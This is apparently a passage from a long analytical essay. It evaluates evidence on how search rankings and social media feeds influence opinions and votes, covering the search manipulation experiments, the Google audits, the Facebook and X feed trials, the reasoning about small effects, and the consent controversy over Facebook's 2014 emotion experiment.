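Searching also changed people's minds without a biased ranking. In the control group, 91 of the 400 people who saw the alternating list with no warning switched candidates (23%), compared with 211 of 800 (26%) in the two biased groups, a difference that chance could explain. The groups differed mainly in the direction of the switches, so the ranking mostly steered people who were ready to change their answer anyway. With the alternating list, 52 people moved to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, which nearly cancelled out. With the biased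 lists, 182 moved to the favoured candidate and only 29 moved away.

Other repeats also come from Epstein's group. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, VMP was 44.1% among the 208 people who used the mock search engine without the answer box being tested. Epstein and Li's experiments on AI, fracking and sexual orientation had 1,137 participants and found increases of 17.8% to 30.9%. If opinion on each question was evenly split at first, those increases amount to a net change of about 9 to 15 people in every 100.

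*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, from 2025, tests Epstein's claim that repeated exposure strengthens the effect. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 14.3% after one biased search and 22.6% after three, while a group that searched only once had a VMP of 11.5%. A later paper from the same group, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, calls the impact of repeated exposure "additive", but three searches had much less than three times the effect of one. Among the 202 participants, the increase between the first search and the third amounted to fewer than ten people. The result supports Epstein against critics who saw no reason to expect any growth, but it doesn't show how large the effect would become over a real campaign.

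These studies use the same basic procedure as the original, so they have the weaknesses that Gelman and Fung identified in it. Repeating the procedure makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the effect, but doesn't show how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment.

### Whether order itself persuades people

A biased ranking could influence people in two ways. They might give more weight to a page because it is near the top (an order effect), or they might read mostly the top pages and be persuaded by what those pages argue (an exposure effect). The original experiments could not separate the two, because the pages at the top of a biased list nearly all favoured the same candidate.

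Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to isolate the effect of result order. The team, from two Dutch universities and IBM, had no connection with Epstein's institute and preregistered the study by publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. It analysed data from 364 people with mild views on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Everyone saw ten search results on a single page, five for each side. The most biased version put all five results for one side first, while the least biased mixed the two sides. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the results.

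Seventy percent of people changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change did not differ detectably between the levels of ranking bias (F = 1.67, p = 0.19). A high p-value alone doesn't show that an effect is absent, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor. They found that the results were 8.56 times as likely if the ranking had no effect on the size of the change as if it had one, which is conventionally considered moderate evidence for no effect.

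However, the main test measured only how far people moved, not which way. Draws and colleagues had planned to include direction but dropped it because half of the lists favoured each side, so movements in opposite directions could have cancelled out. This measure could easily miss an effect like the one in the 2017 experiment, where the biased lists barely increased the number of people who switched but strongly influenced which way they went.

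Draws and colleagues found signs of an effect when they checked whether attitudes shifted toward the side ranked first. Among people who saw the most biased lists, those whose list began with supporting pages became more supportive by an average of 0.50 points, and those whose list began with opposing pages became less supportive by an average of 0.17. The gap between the two groups is nearly half a standard deviation, close to what Cohen called a medium effect. The p-value of 0.01 is suggestive but would not have met the threshold of 0.006 that the team had set for its main tests. There was almost no gap among people who saw the least biased lists.

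The results fit the idea that a ranking works mainly by affecting what people read. With the most biased lists, supporting pages made up 74% of clicks when they came first and 32% when they came last. People who clicked on a larger share of supporting pages also tended to become more supportive (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 participants who opened equal numbers of pages from each side, the side the list favoured made no detectable difference. That group is small, however, and people chose which pages to read, so their clicks could partly reflect opinions they were already forming.

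If this explanation is right, the search engine manipulation effect (SEME) is real, but not every biased ranking meets the conditions for it. Putting one candidate's page first would do little as long as readers also opened a page about the other. Keeping one side off the first page of results would have a much larger effect, because few people look further. Epstein's experiments with warnings fit this explanation, since the warnings that reduced the effect also led people to look further down the list.

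The study by Draws and colleagues is not a close replication of SEME, because it used one page of ten results instead of five pages of six, and public questions instead of candidates. More than half of the participants answered the question about obesity. The researchers suggest that their lists may have been too balanced to produce SEME, and they cite earlier work by other teams in which biased rankings did change attitudes. One of those studies, by Ahmed Allam and colleagues, manipulated search results about vaccination. Teams other than Epstein's have therefore also found that rankings can influence opinions, although the best-known figures for voters come from his group alone.

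### What audits of Google can show

None of these experiments involved Google's own rankings, so they are compatible with both Epstein's claim that Google shifted millions of votes in 2016 and the company's denial that it manipulates results.

Epstein recruits voters who let software save the search results and other content shown on their computers. By late 2023 this monitoring project had more than 13,000 participants across the United States. Collecting results from real users is sensible, because a company could show ordinary results to a regulator and slanted ones to selected voters. But saved search results don't show how anyone voted, so an estimate such as 2.6 million votes has to combine the observed rankings with an assumed effect. It is therefore at least as uncertain as the assumption that laboratory effects carry over to a real campaign.

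Ronald Robertson, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, later led several audits of Google with colleagues at Northeastern University. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) describes a browser extension that 187 Americans installed in the weeks after Donald Trump's first inauguration. The extension ran the researchers' chosen political searches in a normal and a private window at the same time. The private window did not use the person's cookies, so differences between the two sets of results showed how much Google personalized them. Personalization varied with the search term, the user's political preferences and the date, and was greater for people logged in to a Google account.

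Tailored results are not necessarily politically slanted. In *Auditing partisan audience bias within Google search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues also used results from 187 people's browsers, and scored news sites by whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share them on Twitter. They found little evidence of a "filter bubble", in which a search engine gives people results that match their politics.

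*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) drew on a larger project that recorded what people saw when they made their own searches. Americans installed an extension during the 2018 and 2020 election seasons. According to Northeastern University, the final analysis covered 275 participants from 2018 and 418 from 2020, with more than 328,000 sets of search results in total. The researchers again scored news sites by who shared them, from −1 for sites shared only by Democrats to +1 for sites shared only by Republicans.

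| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News they visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, and they differed more in what they chose to open. Differences in search terms and in characteristics such as age largely explained the small gap in what Google showed. This is good evidence that Google was not strongly reinforcing each side's politics.

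The audit provides much less evidence about whether Google favoured a candidate. If Google had given everyone the same slant, Democrats and Republicans would have seen similar results, so comparing groups of users cannot detect such a slant. The overall average score doesn't settle the matter either. Robertson and colleagues warn that zero on their scale is not neutral, so results that score slightly to the left of zero do not show a left-wing bias.

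The scores also apply to whole websites, so a newspaper article praising one candidate gets the same score as an article in the same paper attacking that candidate. Epstein's raters did measure such differences. Stanford University describes an audit of Google results for election candidates that had a similar limitation. It scored the news sources on the first page but left out social media, encyclopedia entries and the candidates' own sites, because the researchers could not give them a meaningful partisan score.

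Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Elected Officials*, collected far more data. They searched for members of the US House of Representatives every day from September to December 2020, using locations in every congressional district. The 20.1 million pages of results came mostly from a small number of mainstream sources, which makes it less likely that Google was promoting obscure partisan sites in ordinary searches for politicians. But the searches were automated, so they could not show whether Google treated individual undecided voters differently. Epstein thinks a company would avoid detection by targeting voters in this way.

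A direct test of Epstein's claim would need search results saved from undecided voters' own computers, and independent raters to score how favourable each page was to each candidate. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what an unbiased ranking would look like. If two-thirds of the relevant and reliable pages about an election criticised one candidate, a list that alternated between the two sides would give them equal space but misrepresent the coverage. A list that reflected the coverage would put that candidate at a disadvantage.

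## When small effects add up across millions of people

Facebook's 2010 voting notice changed whether about four users in every thousand voted. People who think this matters usually multiply:

total change = people reached × average effect per person

An effect of 0.1 percentage points on 10 million people changes what 10,000 of them do. This calculation suits votes particularly well because elections add them up. But if the estimated average effect is wrong, the total is wrong by the same proportion. The calculation also assumes that the effect lasts until election day and that rival campaigns, news coverage or the users themselves don't counteract it. Extra votes for opposing sides also cancel out, so a large total can leave the result almost unchanged.

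### From 340,000 votes to an election result

Bond and colleagues measured a direct effect of 0.39 points, with a standard error of 0.17 points. Scaled up to the whole country, the standard error is about 27,000 votes, so the direct effect, estimated at 60,000 votes, could be as small as 9,000 or as large as 114,000. Every user's contribution to the total comes from the same estimate, so errors don't average out across users, and the standard error remains 44% of the effect after scaling. Only a larger control group would have reduced it.

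The article gives no equivalent range for the 280,000 votes through friends, so the total of 340,000 is useful mainly as a rough figure for estimating what an effect of that size could do.

Spread evenly over the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives, 340,000 votes come to about 780 each. Few House races are that close, and the extra voters would not all support the same candidate. Suppose 52% of them chose one party and 48% the other. The first party would gain 176,800 votes and the second 163,200, a net gain of 13,600 nationally, or 31 per district. In general, if T is the number of extra votes and s is the share that goes to the favoured side:

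net gain = T × (2s − 1)

Extra turnout gives neither side a net gain if the added votes split evenly, however many there are. In Zittrain's scenario, Facebook prompts only one side's supporters to vote, which raises that side's share of the added votes.

| Who sees the message | Extra votes | Share for favoured side | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, extra votes split evenly | 340,000 | 50% | 0 |
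| Everyone, extra votes split 52 to 48 | 340,000 | 52% | 13,600 |
| Only the favoured side's supporters | 176,800 | 100% | 176,800 |
| The same number of people, a tenth of them wrongly identified | 176,800 | 90% | 141,000 |
| One side only, with the full 2010 total | 340,000 | 100% | 340,000 |

The last row makes the scenario sound most alarming, but the 2010 message could not have produced it. Prompting only one side loses the extra votes that came from prompting the other. To get 340,000 votes from one side alone, Facebook would have needed a message about twice as strong or twice as many supporters to send it to. Prompting one side still yields 13 times the net gain of prompting everyone. The table assumes that people influence only friends who vote the same way. Most of the estimated votes came through friends, so politically mixed friendships would reduce the advantage.

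A notice sent to everyone could have changed the result in a state as close as Florida in 2000, without anyone intending it. Florida has about 6% of the US population, so its share of 340,000 extra votes would be around 20,000. If those votes had split 52 to 48 for Gore, his net gain would have been about 800, more than Bush's margin of 537. But if the notice produced only the 60,000 direct votes, the net gain would have been about 140. Nobody knows how the extra votes split in 2010, because public records do not show whom people voted for.

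### One-sided campaigns in practice

Campaigns routinely try to mobilise one side, and in 2020 researchers measured how well an unusually large attempt worked. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues published the results in Nature Human Behaviour in 2023. Their team included Solomon Messing, who had run Facebook's hard-news test in 2012. The campaign spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The experiment covered two million voters in five closely contested states. The voters were chosen because they seemed persuadable and did not follow politics closely.

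On average, the campaign had no detectable effect on turnout. But turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. Multiplying the average effect by the number of voters would give roughly zero and miss the change in the margin. In an electorate with a million voters of each kind, the two effects together would move the margin by 7,000 votes. The evidence is thin, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.7-point gap runs from about zero to 1.4 points. The same calculation therefore gives anywhere from almost no votes to 14,000.

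The rise among Biden leaners took eight months and was about the same size as the effect of Facebook's 2010 notice, which ran for one day. Showing friends' faces may explain some of the difference, but reminders also tend to have smaller effects in presidential elections.

Changing people's choice of candidate is harder still. Kalla and Broockman estimated from 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, that campaign contact in general elections has about zero effect on that choice. They found two kinds of exception. Some campaigns persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to find people who might care. Others had an effect when they contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured opinions immediately, but that effect faded.

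Campaigning as a whole may have an effect even if the estimated effect of one more leaflet or doorstep visit is zero. These experiments add a single contact to everything else a voter hears, much of it from the other side. If one party stopped campaigning and its rival carried on, the result could be quite different.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, came closer to testing a whole campaign. For six weeks before the 2020 election, they replaced the political advertisements in randomly chosen users' feeds with other advertisements. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. On Facebook, users whose feeds were unchanged saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Most of the advertisements for presidential candidates went to supporters of the candidate's own party, and the most common purpose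 was raising money.

Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or views of Trump, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately. For most of the attitudes they measured, the researchers could rule out all but small effects, those below 0.043 standard deviations. The article gives the limit for turnout as 0.0069 percentage points, but an experiment of this size could not be that precise, and the figure makes sense only as a proportion, meaning 0.69 percentage points. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect as large as the 0.39 points from 2010, which means that a trial with tens of thousands of people can miss an effect that would add up to tens of thousands of votes across millions of people.

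### Adding up over time

Multiplying a small effect across people is simpler than adding it up over time. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, a 2019 paper by the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer, defends small effects on both grounds. Its main example is from baseball. The psychologist Robert Abelson calculated in 1985 that the correlation between a player's batting skill and the result of a single turn at bat is only 0.056. He found this hard to believe, since teams pay millions of dollars more for a player who gets a hit 30% of the time than for one who manages 20%.

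A typical player bats about 550 times a season. Over that many turns, the better player will average 165 hits and the worse one 110. Luck typically moves each total by only about ten, so a difference that is nearly invisible in one turn is obvious by the end of the season. The better player's advantage grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

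Hits accumulate because a hit in April still counts in September. Opinions don't work like that unless people retain the change. Suppose that a week of biased content moves an attitude by 0.01 standard deviations, and that a fraction k of any accumulated change survives to the following week. After n weeks, the total is:

0.01 × (1 − kⁿ) ÷ (1 − k)

| Share surviving each week | After 13 weeks | After five years |
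|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 0.93 |

If half of the change disappears every week, the total never exceeds 0.02 standard deviations. If 99% survives each week, five years of the same weak push produces a very large shift. After three months, however, the totals for 90% and 99% survival are still fairly close, so only a very precise trial could distinguish them. The weekly push could also weaken as people get used to it, which may be why three biased searches had much less than three times the effect of one.

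Funder and Ozer acknowledge that repeated effects can level off or even reverse. They also require that researchers first estimate an effect reliably, a condition that people who cite them for the importance of small effects can easily overlook. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 from zero takes about 1,500 people. Funder and Ozer call an effect of that size very small for a single event, but Facebook's effects were smaller. The largest in the emotion experiment correspond to a correlation of about 0.01. For the voting notice, the correlation would be about 0.004 if the groups were equal in size and turnout were 50%. When effects are this small, a minor flaw in a study's procedure can produce the entire result, and a larger sample does not remove the flaw.

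Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, worry that psychologists have gone from automatically dismissing small effects to automatically accepting them. They looked at 48 articles that cited one recent defence of small effects. Thirty-one used it to argue that a finding was important, and none considered any argument against that importance. Primbs and colleagues (2022) also warn that such reasoning could be used to justify any small effect.

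Anvari and colleagues want researchers to name the mechanisms that would enlarge an effect outside the study and those that would shrink it, and to explain why the first should outweigh the second. They use the Facebook voting experiment as an example of a cascade, in which an effect on one person spreads to others. As mechanisms that shrink an effect, they list people getting used to a message, people resisting it, and moods or attitudes returning to their usual level. The new setting can also change the direction of an effect. US programmes to strengthen marriages were based on research with middle-class couples. When the programmes moved to poorer populations, they had a positive effect at one site, none at six and a negative effect at another.

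By this standard, there is a fairly good case that the voting notice's small effects added up. People vote once, on the day they see the message, so the effect has no time to fade. Bond and colleagues also tested whether it spread to other people. The case is much weaker for the emotion experiment, because moods tend to return to normal and nobody followed the users to see whether a second week would have added to the effect.

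### Small shifts in a whole population

In 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the best-known argument for taking small effects seriously. He argued that a small risk of disease spread over many people can produce more cases than a large risk confined to a few. In his figures on Down's syndrome, the risk was 0.7 per thousand births for mothers under 30 and about 13 per thousand for mothers aged 40 to 44. But the younger group had 78% of all babies, and therefore about half of those with the condition, while mothers of 40 and over had only 13% of the affected babies.

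Rose also distinguished why one person gets a disease from why the disease is common in a population. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic, because both groups would smoke the same amount. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose, gives a real example from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, even though 95% of those deaths were among smokers.

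Rose's argument implies that a platform's influence could be important even if it explains almost none of the differences between users. It could also affect the extremes more than the average suggests. If an attitude follows a bell curve and everyone moves 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction, the share of people more than two standard deviations from the old average on that side rises from 2.3% to 3.0%. Nobody would notice such a change in a friend, but the number of people with extreme views on that side would grow by about a third.

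The comparison with disease has limits. Opposing changes in votes or opinions can cancel each other out, unlike cases of heart disease in different towns. Rose could also support his claim that diet mattered by comparing populations with very different diets and disease rates, such as eastern Finland and Japan. A platform that most of a country uses offers no obvious comparison of this kind. His argument is a reason to look for effects on whole populations, but it doesn't show that any particular small effect is important.

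### Trials that changed people's feeds

Facebook's parent company, Meta, worked with academics on several experiments around the 2020 US election, including the one on advertising. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Unlike the 2010 and 2012 experiments, these trials tested the ordinary influence of a feed over weeks or months.

Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with one that showed the newest posts first. On Facebook, the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The new feed changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Another team removed most reshared posts for three months. *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary by CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina,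 reports that people saw much less political news and knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran a third trial over the same three months with 23,377 people. They reduced the share of content from friends, pages and groups that shared each user's politics from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably. One reason may be that only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook was political. People also compensated a little by engaging more often with the like-minded posts that remained.

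Nyhan and colleagues describe these results as precise, and by the usual standards of survey research they are. The results confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but they are compatible with an effect of 0.05. If everyone's attitude shifted by that much, about 2% of people would cross the midpoint. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States at the time, so that would be about 4.6 million people. This calculation is not evidence that such a shift occurred, but it shows that a null result precise enough for most purposes can be too imprecise for a claim about the whole country.

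Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment by Guess and colleagues, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Nobody outside Meta could have controlled these changes, and they altered the ordinary feed, which was the control condition. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the newest-first feed. Using another Facebook data set, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the reported difference.

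The objection is fair, but these numbers do not reverse the finding. Even if the changes had reduced untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the trial, the normal algorithm without them would still have shown about 22% less of it than the newest-first feed did. The drop began on election day, so it could have affected only the last 51 of the trial's 91 days. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and because a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

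The result for attitudes is harder to reinterpret, because the emergency changes probably widened the gap in misinformation between the two feeds, and people's attitudes still did not differ detectably. However, a trial against Meta's normal ranking could have turned out differently in other ways, and Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the changes.

### An algorithm that moved opinion when switched on

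An experiment on X produced a different result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran it without the company's help in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). At the time, X users could choose between a feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and a feed selected by X's algorithm. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using one feed and some the other, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

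Among the 1,206 people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime. Among the other 3,759 people, who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on these opinions. That group was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the missing effect.

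The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and more posts from political activists, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people start following accounts that the algorithm shows them. After seven weeks, people who had switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would then still appear in their newest-first feed after they switched the algorithm off.

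This could explain why the Meta trials found nothing, since their participants had used Facebook's algorithm before the experiment began. But the difference between the two groups on X has another possible explanation. People had to deliberately choose the newest-first feed, and those who do so may respond differently to new content. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

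The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. Like the Meta teams, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on how people felt about the two parties. They did find changes in views on current issues, but Nyhan and colleagues did not directly test most of these. The effect on X was about the size of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out, so they could have missed a slightly weaker one.

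X's algorithm comes closer to uniform influence than anything in the three original experiments. It raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. Yet opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views barely moved, so influence in the same direction does not guarantee the same response. Multiplying the 0.12 by all of X's users would also be wrong, because about three-quarters of the participants were already on the algorithmic feed, and the experiment did not measure how that feed had affected them when they first used it.

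### What three months on some users cannot show

Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans' hostility towards the other party, relative to their feelings about their own, has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Facebook cannot have caused all of this, because it did not exist for the first 26 years. But the figure shows how slowly an important social change can happen. Three months of growth at that rate comes to about 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 600,000 people in each group, by Cohen's sample-size calculation. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that number, but probably still leave it far above the size of the Meta trials. A feed could contribute substantially to such a trend over a decade without having a detectable effect in one autumn.

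Most of these trials also took away something people had used for years. Partly for ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. Such a trial measures how quickly an influence wears off, not how large it was. Three months without cigarettes would not show what 20 years of smoking had done to a man's lungs. Leaving a platform altogether is a stronger test than changing its feed, and Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tried it in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this reduced participants' reported net votes for Trump, but not by enough to meet the threshold Allcott's team had set in advance.

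A trial on some users also leaves everyone else's feed unchanged. Someone given a calmer feed still has friends, relatives and colleagues who use the normal one, and still hears politicians and journalists who write for it. If the platform changed the feed for everybody, those people would change too, and publishers would start producing whatever the new ranking favoured. To measure mass influence, we would need to compare a society where everyone has the new feed with one where nobody does, but the experiment only compares people within the same society. This is Rose's problem again, and randomising individuals does not solve it.

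Platforms regularly make changes for all users. Meta's emergency changes in 2020, for example, left no comparison group whose feeds had stayed the same. A better test would introduce a change in some regions or countries before others and track people's attitudes for several years. It would still miss influences that cross borders, and the platform would have to leave its ranking otherwise unchanged during that time, or at least disclose what it had altered.

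Longer exposure does not necessarily produce a larger effect, and none of these trials lasted long enough to test whether it does. People may learn to ignore a slanted feed or leave for another platform, and rivals or regulators may respond once they notice it. Deeper attitudes may also change at a different pace from opinions about the news. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary of the X study by one author's university, St.Gallen, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows.

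## Whether platforms owe users consent before testing influence on them

No US rule required Facebook to ask for consent before its 2012 emotion experiment, and no general US law would require it in 2026. Whether the company owed users a choice anyway is a moral question, but evidence about what people object to in such tests can help answer it. Surveys suggest that people care a good deal about what a test does to users and much less about its stated purpose. Researchers still disagree about whether people also dislike experiments in themselves. After 2014 Facebook reviewed its research more carefully, but it did not start asking permission for ordinary tests.

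### How the 2014 controversy unfolded

In *Replace, Refine, and Reduce*, part of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, sociologist Matthew Salganik traces the anger over Facebook's emotion experiment to complaints that users had agreed only to the company's standard terms and that nobody outside the company had reviewed the experiment's ethics.

The paper's claim of informed consent rested on the Data Use Policy that users accepted when they opened an account. Within days of the outcry, Forbes reported that the policy in force during the test did not mention research. EPIC, a US privacy group, says on its case page *In re: Facebook* that the September 2011 version did not mention testing or analysis either. Facebook added all three terms in May 2012, four months after the experiment, so the word "research" that Grimmelmann found inadequate was not in the policy when the test ran. Facebook itself had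 published a marked-up copy showing the change, according to a Benton Institute summary of the Forbes report.

*Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) reported that Facebook called it "complete fiction" that it had done research without permission. Facebook argued that companies use customers' information to improve their services whether or not their policies use the word "research". That may be a fair description of business practice, but it is a poor defence of the paper's claim that users gave informed consent, because nobody can give informed consent to an experiment by accepting a document that doesn't mention experiments. The clause added later would hardly have helped, because it covers what Facebook does with information about users, and the test also changed which of their friends' posts they saw.

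Some users in the emotion experiment may have been too young to consent. Kramer and colleagues mention only one condition for selection, that users viewed Facebook in English, and the site accepted users from the age of 13. The voting experiments included only adults.

The test received no outside review because each institution had a reason to leave the matter to another. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) presents their explanations. Cornell University, where Hancock worked and Guillory was a doctoral student, said that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not user data. Cornell's institutional review board concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people and that it had nothing to review. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for the journal PNAS, said the ethics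 had worried her too, but the researchers had told her that their university's board had approved the study, and she thought the journal should not second-guess it.

These accounts conflict. Cornell's board decided that the experiment did not need its approval, which is different from approving it. Fiske understood that the board had treated the results as a "pre-existing dataset", and she told Retraction Watch that the data presumably existed by the time the researchers applied. By that reasoning, any experiment could avoid review if the academics waited until it was over to apply. The paper also credits all three researchers with designing the study, whereas Cornell described its researchers' early role as "initial discussions". If they did help with the design, the board could have reviewed the study before Facebook changed anyone's feed. Grimmelmann calls this way of avoiding review "IRB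 laundering".

Cornell also corrected its press release, which had named the US Army Research Office as a funder. The Laboratorium links to both versions. The mistake mattered because federal money could have brought the study under the Common Rule, the US regulations on research involving human subjects.

PNAS published an expression of concern in early July. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that under the Common Rule, informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases. PNAS requires its authors to follow the rule. But Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when collecting the data, and the rule did not stop academics from using the data afterwards. Verma defended the decision to publish while calling it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of consent. PNAS did not retract the paper or accuse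 anyone of misconduct. But the journal's own policy required a statement that all participants had given informed consent, and the only such statement in the paper was the sentence about the Data Use Policy.

Facebook's first apologies were narrow. On 29 June, Kramer apologised for how the paper described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. He also stressed that the test had affected only about 0.04% of users. That figure seems to leave out the control groups, since all 689,003 people would have been about 0.08%. A few days later Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said the company had communicated the study poorly. Schroepfer went further in October, writing that Facebook should have considered other ways to answer the question and that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the plan, but none of the three said the company should have asked users for consent.

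Several regulators received complaints. On 3 July, EPIC wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the FTC six days later, followed by Grimmelmann and another law professor, Leslie Meltzer Henry. EPIC alleged that Facebook had misled users by not telling them about behavioural testing, and that it had broken a 2012 settlement with the FTC by misrepresenting who could obtain users' data. The second charge had two weaknesses that the first did not share. By EPIC's own dates, the settlement took effect six months after the experiment, and Cornell said its researchers had never had access to user data.

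Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* reports that the FTC declined to say whether it was investigating. The FTC never announced a case over the emotion experiment. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office said it would question Facebook and consult its Irish counterpart. Facebook's Irish company was responsible for all users outside the United States and Canada, according to Out-Law News, so the Irish regulator was in the stronger position. It asked Facebook for an explanation, but its 2014 annual report contained only 78 words on the company, according to The Next Web's *Irish privacy regulator's annual report spends just 78 words on Facebook* (2015). No regulator is known to have fined Facebook or ordered it to change anything because of the experiment.

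### Why the other two studies drew less protest

The review board at the University of California, San Diego approved the 2010 voting experiment and, as Jones and colleagues report, its 2012 repeat. The researchers did not ask users for consent in either trial. US rules allow a board to waive consent when a study carries minimal risk, does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Meyer argued in June 2014 that a board could legitimately have approved the emotion experiment too. She and 32 other ethicists wrote in Nature the next month that the experiment was "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law". If they were right, proper review might have answered one of the two complaints that Salganik describes and still let the experiment run without users' consent.

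A few critics thought people were angry about the wrong study. Sifry wrote in July 2014 that Facebook's voting message was the real manipulation to worry about. The stakes were higher in the voting study, because extra votes can affect who governs everyone, including people who have never used Facebook, while the emotion experiment barely changed what its subjects wrote.

Participants in the search experiments had agreed most clearly to take part, because they had signed up for paid research. But the researchers did not tell them beforehand that the rankings were slanted, and in India tried to shift voters' choices during a real election. The search experiments were the only ones of the three sets designed to change whom people would vote for, and they drew the least protest over consent.

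The size of the possible harm therefore doesn't explain the different reactions well, and secrecy explains more. Users could see the voting notice at the top of the page, even if they didn't know that Facebook was withholding it from others, while nobody could see that posts were missing from a feed. But the 2012 hard-news test was just as hidden, lasted more than two months and caused much less anger. People may also judge a test by its purpose, or by whether they would welcome the influence, since most people approve of voting but few want a company to make their friends seem gloomier.

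In *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014) tested some of these explanations during the controversy. In early July they asked 3,539 American workers on Mechanical Turk about five experiments, including Facebook's. Each worker read one of ten versions of the Facebook experiment, chosen at random, then said whether they would want someone they cared about to take part and whether the researchers should be allowed to proceed. The main analysis covers the 2,102 people who had not heard of the real study.

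| Version of the Facebook test | Should not proceed | Would not want someone they cared about included |
|---|---|---|
| As Facebook ran it | 24% | 35% |
| Hide only positive posts | 31% | 39% |
| Hide only negative posts | 26% | 31% |
| No mention of improving the product | 25% | 37% |
| Promise not to use results for advertising | 32% | 42% |
| Add positive or negative posts | 17% | 26% |
| Add only positive posts | 14% | 20% |
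| Run by Twitter | 16% | 27% |

Changing the stated purpose made little difference. A promise not to use the results for advertising may have raised suspicions, though the rise could be due to chance. Adding happy posts instead of hiding posts cut both kinds of objection by more than 40%, although the researchers would still have been steering people's feeds to affect what those people wrote. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only this version differed clearly from the original. On the question about proceeding, the difference was clear only when the analysis used all four possible answers. With about 200 people per version, the survey could have missed moderate effects of the other changes.

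These results suggest that people care whether they would welcome the influence, but they don't show that people are indifferent to consent. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo deliberately left consent out of the descriptions, so some respondents may have assumed that Facebook would ask for it. Among people who already knew about the real study and read the unaltered version, 46% said it should not proceed, nearly twice the share among those who didn't know. Media criticism may have persuaded them, or they may have been reacting to the lack of consent they had read about. They were only slightly more critical of the other experiments, so a general dislike of research cannot explain much of the gap.

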